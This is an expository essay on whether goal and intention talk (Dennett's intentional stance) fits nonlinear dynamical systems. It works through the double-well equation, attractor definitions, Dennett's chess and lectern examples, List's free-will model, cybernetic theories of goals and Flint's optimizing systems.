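# Whether the intentional stance applies to nonlinear dynamical systems, including humans and artificial agents

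## The question and the terms it uses

The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes over time. People apply the stance to a dynamical system when they describe a physical process as if it had a goal, for example by saying that water wants to run downhill, a thermostat tries to hold 20 degrees, or a chatbot meant to mislead its user. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about when this is justified. The hard cases are mostly nonlinear systems, whose rate of change is not a linear function of their state, because such systems can have several separate end states, cycles that sustain themselves, or chaos. People, robots and language models (programs that write text by repeatedly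 predicting the next word or piece of a word) are all nonlinear systems.

A very small member of the class is enough to start the argument. Its state is a single number x, and its rule is

dx/dt = x − x³

The rate of change is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a system that starts exactly at one of these values stays there. Between 0 and 1 the rate is positive and x rises. Above 1 the rate is negative and x falls. Negative values mirror this behavior and move toward −1. A run that starts at 0.1 moves slowly at first, reaches about 0.26 after one unit of time and about 0.90 after three, and is within a quarter of a percent of 1 after five.

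The three resting points differ in what happens after a small push. Near each one, the displacement grows or shrinks at a rate given by the slope of x − x³, which is 1 − 3x². At 1 and −1 the slope is −2, so a small displacement shrinks as e^(−2t), and only about a seventh of it remains after one unit of time. At 0 the slope is +1, so the displacement grows as e^t. A system can rest at 0 only if it starts exactly there and nothing disturbs it.

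Suppose someone watches a dozen runs that all start from positive values, nudges the system a few times, sees it return each time, and reports that the system wants to be at 1. The report correctly predicts the response to the next nudge, but the equation predicts this too and also gives the speed of the return. The report is also wrong about a run that starts at −0.1 and ends at −1. The observer can repair it by saying that the system wants to be at 1 or −1, whichever is on its side of zero, but that is just a clumsy paraphrase of the equation.

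In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed the unity condition, a test of whether attributing a want adds anything to a mechanical account. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Bennett thought it incredible that physiology would find any feature that all these episodes share but behaviour unrelated to food lacks. Saying "it wants food" therefore groups episodes that the mechanical account treats separately. For x − x³, one line of algebra already covers every run, so attributing a want seems to add nothing. That conclusion does not automatically extend to a system with a billion interacting parts whose equation nobody can write down, and most of the dispute is about systems of that kind.

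### Where trajectories end up

The state space is the set of all possible states, which here is the number line. A trajectory is the path the state takes through that space from a given start. A fixed point is a resting point, such as 1.

A single variable that follows a fixed rule of this kind cannot oscillate, because to return it would have to pass some value in both directions, and the rule allows only one direction at each value. Oscillation is possible in a plane. Suppose the distance r from a centre follows the same equation, dr/dt = r − r³, while the angle advances at constant speed. Every trajectory that starts away from the centre then approaches or stays on the circle of radius 1 as it keeps going round. A closed loop that neighbouring trajectories approach in this way is a limit cycle.

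In a system with three or more dimensions, a trajectory can stay within a bounded region without ever repeating, while two trajectories that start close together soon diverge. The set on which this happens is usually called a strange attractor, a term that has never had a precise definition. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, noted that people associate the term with two properties, a fractal shape and chaotic motion, and that either can occur without the other. He gave examples of a fractal set on which the motion is almost periodic and a smooth circle on which it is completely chaotic.

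The basin of attraction of an end state is the set of all starting points that lead to it. The basin of the fixed point at 1 is every positive number, the basin of −1 is every negative number, and 0 is the border between them. The transient is the behaviour before the system arrives at its end state. Since x gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, where the transient stops depends on how close counts as arrival.

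The "final state" of a run of finite length is the state the system is in when the run ends. For unlimited time, mathematicians use the omega limit set, which contains every state that the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. For a trajectory that starts at 0.1, this set contains only the point 1. In the planar example, it is the whole circle. For a trajectory that starts at exactly 0, it contains only the point 0. That point is a final state but not an attractor, because it attracts no other trajectory.

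A set usually counts as an attractor only if it attracts a whole neighbourhood. *Theory of Input Driven Dynamical Systems*, a 2012 tutorial by Manjunath, Tiňo and Jaeger, gives a standard version of this definition for systems that move in discrete steps. The set must be closed and non-empty, the system's rule must map it onto itself, trajectories that start close enough to it must stay close, and every trajectory from some surrounding region must converge to it.

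Milnor thought that definitions of this sort leave out too much. His main example is the rule that replaces x with x² − c, where c is about 1.4012. From almost every starting value, repeating the rule produces values that converge on one intricate, dust-like set of points. But every interval, however short, also contains starting values that lead to some other cycle and stay there. Every neighbourhood of the set therefore contains values that don't converge on it, so under most of the older definitions the rule has no attractor, even though a random starting value leads to the set with probability one. Milnor's own definition therefore has two conditions. The starting points that lead to the set must have positive measure (roughly, positive length, area or volume, so that a random starting point has some chance of being among them), and no smaller closed set may attract all of those points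 except a collection of measure zero.

A Milnor attractor can be very fragile, however. In another of his examples, an angle θ moves at each step to θ + sin²θ. The angle can only move forwards, and it settles at 0 or π. Both are attractors under his definition, yet the slightest forward push from 0 sends the angle all the way to π. Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) use a separate term, "attracting set", for sets that also meet a stability condition. People are inclined to call an end state a goal partly because the system returns to it after a disturbance. The neighbourhood definition guarantees this for small disturbances, whereas Milnor's guarantees only a nonzero chance of reaching the end state in the first place. Systems without friction have no attractors in the neighbourhood sense, apart from trivial cases such as the whole space. An ideal pendulum, for example,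 never swings less widely than it did at the start. MathWorld's *Attractor* accordingly distinguishes conservative systems from dissipative ones, in which volumes of state space shrink.

One can establish where trajectories of x − x³ go without solving the equation. Take

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2

Its graph is shaped like a W, with two dips of depth 1/4 at −1 and 1 and a hump at 0, hence the name double well. The slope of V is x³ − x, which is exactly the rate of change of x with its sign reversed. Along any trajectory, then,

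dV/dt = (x³ − x)(x − x³) = −(x − x³)²

which is negative everywhere except at the three resting points. V falls for as long as x moves, it cannot fall below −1/4, and so x has to settle. A function that falls along every trajectory until the system comes to rest is a Lyapunov function. On the run from 0.1, V drops from about −0.005 towards −0.25.

V is not the only function that falls along every trajectory, which is one reason for caution about reading it as the thing the system is trying to minimise. Multiplying V's slope by e^(−x), which is positive everywhere, and integrating gives another such function. It has its dips in the same two places, but now the dip at −1 is nearly three times as deep as the dip at 1. The motion of x is identical in both descriptions, so the relative depth of the wells reflects the choice of function and doesn't show which end state the system would rather be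 in.

### Tending, having a goal, intending

"It wants to be at 1" can mean that the system tends to 1, that 1 is its goal, or that it intends to be at 1. People easily shift between these claims, though each needs different evidence.

The double-well system provably tends to 1 from any positive start. A goal adds a standard of success. If 1 is the goal, a run that ends at −1 has gone wrong, but nothing in the equation corresponds to going wrong. An intention is a mental state of being committed to doing something, so anyone who ascribes one is making a claim about a mind. Ordinary cases show that one of the three can be present without another. Every human life tends to death, but few people would call death the goal of a life. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it intends nothing. A man who resolves each January to take up running, and has stopped by March, intends to run regularly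 but has no tendency to do so.

The word "intentional" can also be confusing, because in philosophy it refers to intentionality, the property of being about something. Franz Brentano revived this notion in the nineteenth century. The belief that the shop closes at six has intentionality because it is about the shop, even though it involves no intention. Intentions are one kind of state with this property, alongside beliefs, hopes, fears and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses the word in this wide sense. It defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by attributing such states to it, and lists intentions beside beliefs and desires as examples. So if the intentional stance works on a chess program, it follows directly that crediting the program with beliefs and desires predicts its moves. Whether the program also has intentions, in the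 sense of standing commitments to a plan, is a further question.

Dennett distinguished the intentional stance from two others. From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one predicts that it will do what it is designed to do, assuming nothing is broken. From the intentional stance, one works out what a rational agent in the thing's position would believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. For the double well, a prediction from the physical stance takes one line, and the other two stances add nothing to it.

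### People, robots and language models

Calling a person a dynamical system means only that their body and brain have some state at each moment, and that the next state depends on the current one and on input from outside. Nobody can write down the rule for how the state changes, and nothing about minds follows from this description alone.

Outside influences complicate the picture of attractors, though. Beer (1995), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction*, modelled an agent and its environment as two coupled systems that in general jointly produce the agent's behaviour. His later work *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* applies this approach to a simulated agent. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds variants and keeps the better performers, had shaped the agent's small nervous system until the agent caught circular objects and avoided diamond-shaped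 ones. Beer analysed the agent together with its surroundings, then the interaction between the two, then the neurons. If that is the right way to study it, the end state "next to a circle" belongs to the agent and its surroundings together, and studying the nervous system alone may not reveal it.

The double well can illustrate how an input changes an attractor. With a constant push u, the rule becomes dx/dt = x − x³ + u. For small u there are still two stable points, slightly shifted. Once u exceeds about 0.385, the left one vanishes, and a system that had been resting near −1 moves to the right one. When the push is removed, the system settles at 1 and stays there, so a brief input has moved it permanently even though the rule is back to what it was.

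An attractor can't be defined as a fixed set when the input keeps changing. Manjunath and colleagues give the example of a number x between 0 and 1, which one input replaces with x² and another with 1 − x². If the two inputs alternate, almost every starting value converges on the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. The set {0, 1} describes this attractor poorly because it omits when the system is near each value. It also fails to distinguish two versions of the pattern, one running two steps behind the other, that attract different starting values. Manjunath and colleagues conclude that with a changing input the attractor has to be a sequence of sets that varies over time, and they remark that researchers on brains and robots have often used the word "attractor" only in an intuitive sense. Some engineers now deliberately design systems whose attractors change with the input. *Ghost Attractor Networks*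 (2026) proposes a decoder that combines sight, body position and a language instruction into a signal that reshapes a landscape like V at every step.

Learning changes the rule itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) separates a language model's training from its generation of text. In training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (its millions or billions of internal parameters) to reduce the loss, a measure of its prediction error. If the steps were tiny and noise-free, the weights would move down the slope of the loss just as x moves down the slope of V, and the loss would be a Lyapunov function. Real training takes finite, noisy steps, and the loss sometimes spikes. The weights do not change during generation, so training determines which end states generation can have, and further training can change them. People, by contrast, keep learning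 while they act.

Generation is a loop whose state is the text so far. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token.

Whether this process has attractors depends on what one takes the state to be. If the state is the whole text, it grows at every step and can never recur, so, as Farid points out, talk of loops and attractors has to concern only the recent tokens. Real models, however, have a finite memory. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the cut-off as an operation that keeps only the last stretch of text, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI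 model. If the state is that stretch and the program always takes the likeliest token, the process must eventually enter a cycle, because the number of possible states is finite. But there are around 10 to the power 4,800 of them, so this guarantee has no practical use. If the program instead draws at random from the full vocabulary, every token keeps some probability, so the text can leave any loop, and strictly no region smaller than the entire state space can trap it. An apparent attractor is then a region where the text lingers. Milnor described something close to this, a region left behind by a vanished attractor, where trajectories can stay for so long that it is hard to distinguish from an attractor in practice. *Chaos in reason* (2026) instead takes the state to be the model's internal vectors, which the architecture keeps within bounds.

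A fourth choice is to treat each complete text as one state. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models now at least two generations old paraphrase a sentence, then each resulting paraphrase, for fifteen rounds. The wording settled into a cycle of two, with each version resembling the one two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means exact repetition, Llama3-70B, with a relatively weak cycle, scored 0.60 on English sentences and GPT-4o scored 0.81; the cycle was particularly strong in Qwen2.5-72B. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched prompts at random and when they passed the text from one model to another. A language model therefore reaches this end state from many starts and returns to it after interference, but it would be odd to call the state a goal, because the task was to produce variety.

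### Two readings of "legitimate"

Asking whether a system can legitimately be said to want its end state can mean asking whether speaking this way helps anyone predict what the system will do, or whether the system really has the want. The answers can differ. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of a view on which there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". Stephen Stich, in a paper reprinted in his *Collected Papers, Volume 1* (2011), quotes an early passage in which Dennett calls some computers intentional systems whether or not they can have thoughts or desires. Dennett later compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and in *Real Patterns* he noted that some critics attacked the comparison because centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others because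 they are obviously real. Usefulness is often enough for an engineer, but a court deciding whether a man meant to kill needs more than a formula that predicts his movements.

There are five positions on these two readings. Dennett holds that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when it reliably predicts what the system does, and that any such system is a "true believer", meaning that it really has those beliefs and desires. Others identify a goal with an attractor, which would give the double well two goals, one at each dip. A more cautious view is that self-organizing systems, such as the convection cells that form in a heated fluid, behave as if they intended their end states. A fourth view is that an intention is a state of the agent's own dynamics that shapes what it does next, whether or not the intended result comes about. Finally, critics of inferring mental states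 from end states argue that reliably reaching an end state is not enough for having a goal, let alone an intention.

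## Dennett's view that attribution is justified where it predicts

Dennett's standard example is a person who plays chess against a computer and tries to guess its next move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett compared three ways of guessing. From the physical stance, the player would trace the effects of a move through the machine's circuits. This would work in principle, but there are too many physical variables for anyone to do it. In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer mainly when it has failed, for example when they predict that nothing will happen because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the player would ignore the circuits and work through the program's instructions by hand, which gives the right answer unless something breaks.

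By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. A player could still predict a program's move by working out which move was best, given the rules and the aim of winning. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The player must assume that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good, so the prediction can fail in more ways than one made from the design alone. The program may have a weakness, several moves may be equally good, or the player may be too poor at chess to find the best one.

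*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981; reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*, 1987) describes how to predict behavior by attributing beliefs and desires. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, usually all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then works out which desires it ought to have. For people, these start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever they think will bring these about. The predictor expects the agent to do what would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool thinks so because he seems to see one and knows that he is sitting a yard away. The predictor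 starts by assuming perfect rationality and assumes less as mistakes turn up.

The intentional stance seldom lets us predict a single act. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and the stance narrows our prediction to those. It won't let us predict which shares a trader will buy today, but it may give us good grounds for thinking that she won't buy utilities.

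Two thought experiments in *Intentional Systems* show how attributing beliefs helps predict behaviour. Dennett used them to argue against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour from stimuli and responses without mentioning beliefs. In one, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and the experimenter then moves the bar slightly out of reach. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would jab its nose into the air. If we assume instead that the mouse wants food and believes the bar will provide it, we expect it to take a fifth step.

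A follower of Skinner could reply that the mouse had learned to produce an effect, the bar going down. So Dennett imagined a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two drawings and then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. If he had simply learned to pick the longer drawing, the illusion would not affect him, but he will pick the one that looks longer. Dennett ran neither experiment and relied on what everyone would expect. The second case is still a good one, because a tendency towards an end state, or even a desire for it, doesn't predict this error, and we can predict it only by attributing a false belief to the man.

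Dennett did not think that predicting behaviour from the intentional stance explained it. He called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes the rationality that psychology has to explain. Describing a signal or a command inside a brain assumes something there that can understand it. Dennett called this assumption a "loan of intelligence", and held that the theorist has to replace it with a mechanism that does the same work without an intelligent reader. So on his account, predicting a chess computer's moves from its supposed aims does not confirm any particular theory of what happens inside it.

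### The lectern and the Martians

If successful prediction is enough to justify attributing beliefs and desires, the intentional stance seems to apply to everything. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in front of him as an example. Suppose we attribute to the lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to remain there. If we also assume that it is rational, we will correctly predict that it stays where it is.

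Dennett answers that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern doesn't give people any predictive power they lacked before. Everybody already knew what the lectern would do, and he picked the belief and desire to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. The objection to the lectern also applies to the double well, x − x³, because its equation already gives every prediction.

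But what counts as practical depends on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians so intelligent that they can predict human behaviour from the motions of particles. They can say days in advance what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. If they don't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat, then people seem to be believers only from the point of view of observers who can't predict them from physics.

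Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They miss the pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In another version, a Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone confirm that someone is bringing the boss home within the hour, and ask for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after computing every interaction along the way, including the braking at a junction five miles off that prevents a collision, and it can't explain how the human succeeded without those calculations.

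This reply proves less than it seems to, because the Martians could also compute the alternatives. They could vary the finger movements, rerun the calculation and find the market unchanged. They could therefore find the pattern, though they don't need it to make predictions. The argument does show that the events grouped under "ordering 500 shares" have something in common, even though a particle-by-particle account treats each of them separately. Bennett's unity condition requires the same kind of grouping. This is enough for Dennett's claim that people are free to take the stance or not, but that how well it works when they do is an objective fact.

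### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to define what it means for a pattern to exist. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and then adding random noise, very little in one picture and enough in another to hide the pattern completely. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, a shorter message can describe the alternating black and white dots and then list the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. From this, Dennett derived his criterion that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

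Noise reduces the number of bits the rule saves. It takes about ten bits to name one dot out of 900, so ten exceptions add about a hundred bits to the rule. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming them one by one takes over 2,000 bits, which is longer than the full list, although a more efficient code could use about 730. If half of them are wrong at random, no code saves anything, so there is no pattern left.

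Dennett then applied the idea to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step, and for any other number it is off. For example, a row of three cells that are on becomes a column. The middle cell has two neighbours on and stays on, the end cells have only one each and go off, and the cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come on. At the next step the column turns back into a row.

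The game is a deterministic dynamical system. It is nonlinear because an empty cell comes on with three live neighbours but stays off with two or four. A "glider", made of five live cells, moves diagonally across the grid, and another configuration, called an "eater", can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Such parts could in principle form a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program, including one that plays chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

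Suppose such a machine is playing chess against itself and two people want to predict its next move. The one who takes the physical stance must know the state of every cell and apply the rule to trillions of cells over several hundred thousand steps, about a billion billion updates. Her prediction will be perfect, though she may not notice that the result is a chess move. The one who takes the intentional stance needs to know that the machine is a chess computer, the current position, the rules of chess, and which streams of gliders stand for which moves. He can then work out the best move in his head. His prediction will be wrong if the program plays badly, or if stray debris drifts in and wrecks the machine before the game ends. It also leaves the states of almost all the individual cells unpredicted.

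The chess description enormously reduces the computation needed for prediction, but Chaitin's definition counts only the length of a description, not the time it takes to compute anything from it. The starting configuration and Conway's rule already describe the Life grid's entire history, and they are far shorter than a list of every cell at every step. The chess description is shorter still because it leaves nearly everything out, but its main advantage is that people can use it to make predictions.

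A worse problem is that the criterion, taken literally, also counts the lectern's desire as a real pattern, because "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a list of the lectern's positions at every moment. To exclude the desire, Dennett has to compare the intentional description with the best rival description, here "it stays put", rather than with a list.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far *Real Patterns* commits Dennett to realism, and proposes a stricter test: a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having that pattern. A short program could read the chess computer's glider streams as moves. A program that read a game of chess into the jiggling of atoms in a rock would have to contain the game already. The test therefore rules out far-fetched interpretations, but it is less clear that it rules out attributing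 a desire to the lectern, which takes hardly any interpreting.

### Does belief depend on the observer?

Dennett's statements about the observer's role changed. In 1971 he held that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer is trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Ten years later he admitted that he had sometimes invited the interpretation that belief is relative to the observer, and he rejected it. He rejects it again with the words "whether or not anyone can find that description", which imply that a pattern's existence does not depend on anyone's abilities.

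Dennett accepted, however, that attribution still depends partly on the interpreter. He imagined Brown and Jones, who give accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires that agree in outline but differ in detail. Both predict her behaviour well, and each treats the occasional failure as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thought that even if she does, Brown need not have had the right account of her mind, because Jones may have been right just as often in other cases where they disagreed. He concluded that two conflicting patterns can both be real, and that there may be no further fact that decides between them.

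This is hard to accept about a suicide, where most people would say that Ella either intended it or did not. Dennett conceded that the evidence would favour Brown in the last moments before the act, but replied that anyone who used such details earlier would have left the intentional stance for one of the others. His reply is consistent, but it means that even if the test of prediction shows that Ella has beliefs and desires, it may not settle whether she had one particular intention.

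### List's two levels

Someone who predicts the chess computer's move from its aims may be left with several good moves, although the cells already determine which one it will make. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) argues that when the system is a person, the alternatives can be truly possible, and don't merely reflect what the predictor doesn't know. He credits Dennett with much of the inspiration, but his version is more formal.

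List starts with a set of physical states and a set of possible histories, where a history h assigns a physical state h(t) to each time t. The system is deterministic if any two histories that agree up to some time also agree at all later times. He then adds a function σ that assigns to each physical state an "agential state", the state of a person and their surroundings as psychology or decision theory would describe it. Many physical states share one agential state, but each physical state has only one, so the agential state can't change unless the physical state does. Applying σ at every moment turns the physical history h into an agential history σ(h(t)). An action is possible for the agent at a given time if it happens in at least one agential history that matches the actual one up to that time.

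In the double well, a coarse description can allow several futures even though no run ever branches. We can divide the line into left (below −0.1), middle (from −0.1 to 0.1) and right (above 0.1), and check the system once per unit of time. A run that starts at 0.01 is in the middle at times 0, 1 and 2, and on the right at time 3, when x is about 0.20. A run that starts at −0.01 is its mirror image, so it is in the middle at the same times and on the left at time 3. In the coarse description, both runs have the same history up to time 2, "middle, middle, middle", which therefore has two possible continuations.

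The example also shows that almost any coarse description of a deterministic system will produce open futures. Nobody would say that the double well could have gone the other way in any sense that matters for freedom, so List needs a reason to take one coarse description seriously. His reason is that the scientific theories that best explain human action use agential states. He thinks people should accept what those theories treat as possible, just as they accept beliefs and desires. He adds that some scientific discoveries could refute him, but that these would also threaten the practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires.

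Critics mostly accept the mathematics of List's model. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, say the model is consistent but falls short philosophically. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and concludes that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level.

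Cyr and Gilley (2025) make the most recent criticism in *No Easy Compatibilism*. They argue that holding fixed the laws and every physical fact about the past leaves only one possible future, and therefore only one possible action, since the physical facts settle the agential ones. In the double well, a system that started at 0.01 had to end up on the right. List gets his alternatives by holding fixed only the coarse facts. Cyr and Gilley class this as an unacknowledged version of an older strategy, which denies that the past or the laws limit what a person is free to do, and they argue that List gives no reason to find his version more acceptable.

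This seems right as a criticism of List on free will. It is a much weaker objection to Dennett's view of attribution, which doesn't require that the chess computer could have made another move. The intentional description only has to narrow the options with less computation than any rival description, and it can do that even if the physical facts always allowed just one of them.

### How much a thermostat believes

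Predictive gain comes in degrees, and Dennett accepted that belief does too. He thought the intentional stance works on things such as clams, apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and even lightning, which an electrician had told him always wants to find the best way to the ground. He admitted that this was a motley collection, but he declined to draw a line between the real believers and the rest, because he thought the task would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling. John Searle tried to draw that line by distinguishing real from as-if intentionality.

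Dennett says a thermostat might have about six beliefs, for example that the room is too hot or that the boiler is off. Even this attributes too much to it, because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Strictly, it can believe only that something is too high or too low. Its belief is about the boiler only because it is connected to the boiler.

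Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until its internal states make sense only as beliefs about heat and about this particular room. No single addition turns it from a mere device into a believer. But Dennett also said that the difference of degree is so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works inside.

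Dennett's argument for disqualifying the lectern should also disqualify the thermostat, since an engineer understands a thermostat completely and gains nothing by crediting it with beliefs. But his definition of an intentional system provides a way to distinguish them, because it requires behaviour that the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". The lectern's supposed belief and desire yield only the prediction that it will stay put, while the thermostat's yield different predictions as the room warms and cools. The double well falls somewhere between them. It does more than the lectern, because it returns to 1 after a small push from either side, but it has no part that registers conditions around it the way a thermostat's sensor registers room temperature.

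## The view that a goal is an attractor

For Dennett, whether a thermostat wants a warm room depends on how much that description helps someone predict what the thermostat does. Many engineers and biologists have preferred to define a goal as a state that a system's trajectories lead to, whether or not anyone is predicting them. On this view, 20 degrees is the goal if a heated room returns to that temperature from above and below, and does so again after someone opens a window.

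### From feedback to attractors

Scientists long distrusted talk of goals because a goal lies in the future, and a future state cannot influence what happens now. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a way round this problem. They associated purposive behaviour with negative feedback, in which a machine measures the effect of its last output and uses it to correct the next. A heat-seeking missile steers by where its target is now, so nothing in the future has to act on it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, counts the three among the pioneers of a family of theories.

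Suppose a machine's error e is its signed distance from a target, and at each step the machine moves toward the target by g times e. The remaining error is (1 − g)e. If g is 0.5, the error halves at every step. If g is 1.5, the machine overshoots each time but still ends up half as far away. If g is 2.5, the error grows with every correction, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. The target is therefore an attractor when g is between 0 and 2, but when g is above 2 the same rule drives the machine away from it.

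In 1962 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), analysed self-organization as the automatic movement of a dynamical system towards equilibrium. This process needs no measuring device. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), by the Brussels systems theorist Francis Heylighen, translates Ashby's "equilibrium" as "attractor".

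The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directed behaviour by two properties, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if the system reaches it from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if, within limits, the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. Nagel's example was the blood of mammals, which is about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, until the proportion returns to normal. Nagel defined both properties without referring to purpose, so he could hope to explain goals in purely causal terms.

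### Heylighen's five features

Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* identifies a goal with a far-from-equilibrium attractor. "Far from equilibrium" means that a flow of energy or matter keeps the system where it is, and that the system would settle somewhere else if the flow stopped. A goal in this sense requires no designer, vital force or conscious intention. Heylighen argues that attractors explain all five features that earlier theorists had used to define goal-directedness: equifinality (reaching the same end from different starts), plasticity, persistence, concerted action and negative feedback.

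Equifinality and persistence follow from the definition of a basin alone. Let A be an attractor and B its basin, the states that lead to A. If B contains any states outside A, then different starts lead to the same end, which is equifinality. For persistence, suppose a disturbance moves the state from x to y. The rule depends only on the present state, so from then on the system behaves as if it had started at y. If y is in B, the system ends up at A, and no part of it has to detect the disturbance. In the double well, a system pushed from 0.9 to 0.2 still goes to 1, but if the push takes it to −0.1, it goes to −1.

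Plasticity is nearly as easy to get, since runs that start at 0.2 and at 3 approach 1 from opposite sides. Negative feedback appears near each stable point, where a small displacement causes movement in the opposite direction. With several variables, though, a displacement can grow for a while before it shrinks. Concerted action is harder to get. If two double wells in different laboratories are described as one system with two variables, that system has an attractor at (1, 1), although neither well affects the other.

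None of these derivations uses distance from equilibrium. Heylighen requires it to keep death from counting as a goal, since his 2014 work calls death the only true equilibrium state of a living organism, one that it can enter but never leave. But if every organism eventually dies, being alive is not strictly an attractor. Heylighen concedes that systems exposed to random events generally have no strict attractors, because some event can always push them out. Survival is then only a region where the system stays for a while, as a language model's text does in a loop.

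In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021), Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen look for the origin of such goals in networks of chemical reactions. Earlier accounts of the origin of life started from sets of molecules that help produce one another, which Busseniers and colleagues consider too unstable and too dependent on their surroundings. They instead define perturbations, actions and goals within a mathematical theory that specifies when a network of reactions can maintain itself.

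### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) applies much the same idea to software and robots. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so despite disturbances. (By the argument above, the condition about disturbances adds nothing as long as they leave the system inside the basin.) Flint counts whatever does the optimizing as part of the system. Builders sealed in a chamber with food, bricks and a blueprint form one system that moves towards a finished house, and if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it.

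His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It takes an estimate x, computes the slope of (x² − 2)², moves x downhill by a thousandth of that slope, and repeats. If someone overwrites the estimate during the run, the program still arrives at 1.41421356, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer.

However, the basin is smaller than Flint supposed when he said that the first estimate can be any number. The function (x² − 2)² is another double well, with dips at plus and minus the square root of two. If the program starts at −1, it returns −1.414, and if it starts at 0, it stops at once because the slope there is zero. From 20 it also ends at −1.414, because the first step carries it across to about −11.8. From anything above about 22.4, the steps grow without limit, as the corrections did when g was 2.5. The basin depends on the function and the step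 size, not on the programmer's wish for the positive root.

Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that works to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing a single bit of its memory may disable it. A different small change may make the robot carry the ball to the top instead, and Flint calls a system that can be redirected this way retargetable. The ball alone is not retargetable. A tree is an intermediate case, since changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. Flint leaves open whether optimization requires intention. He counts the tree as an optimizing system but not an agent, and a program that only recognises faces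 as neither.

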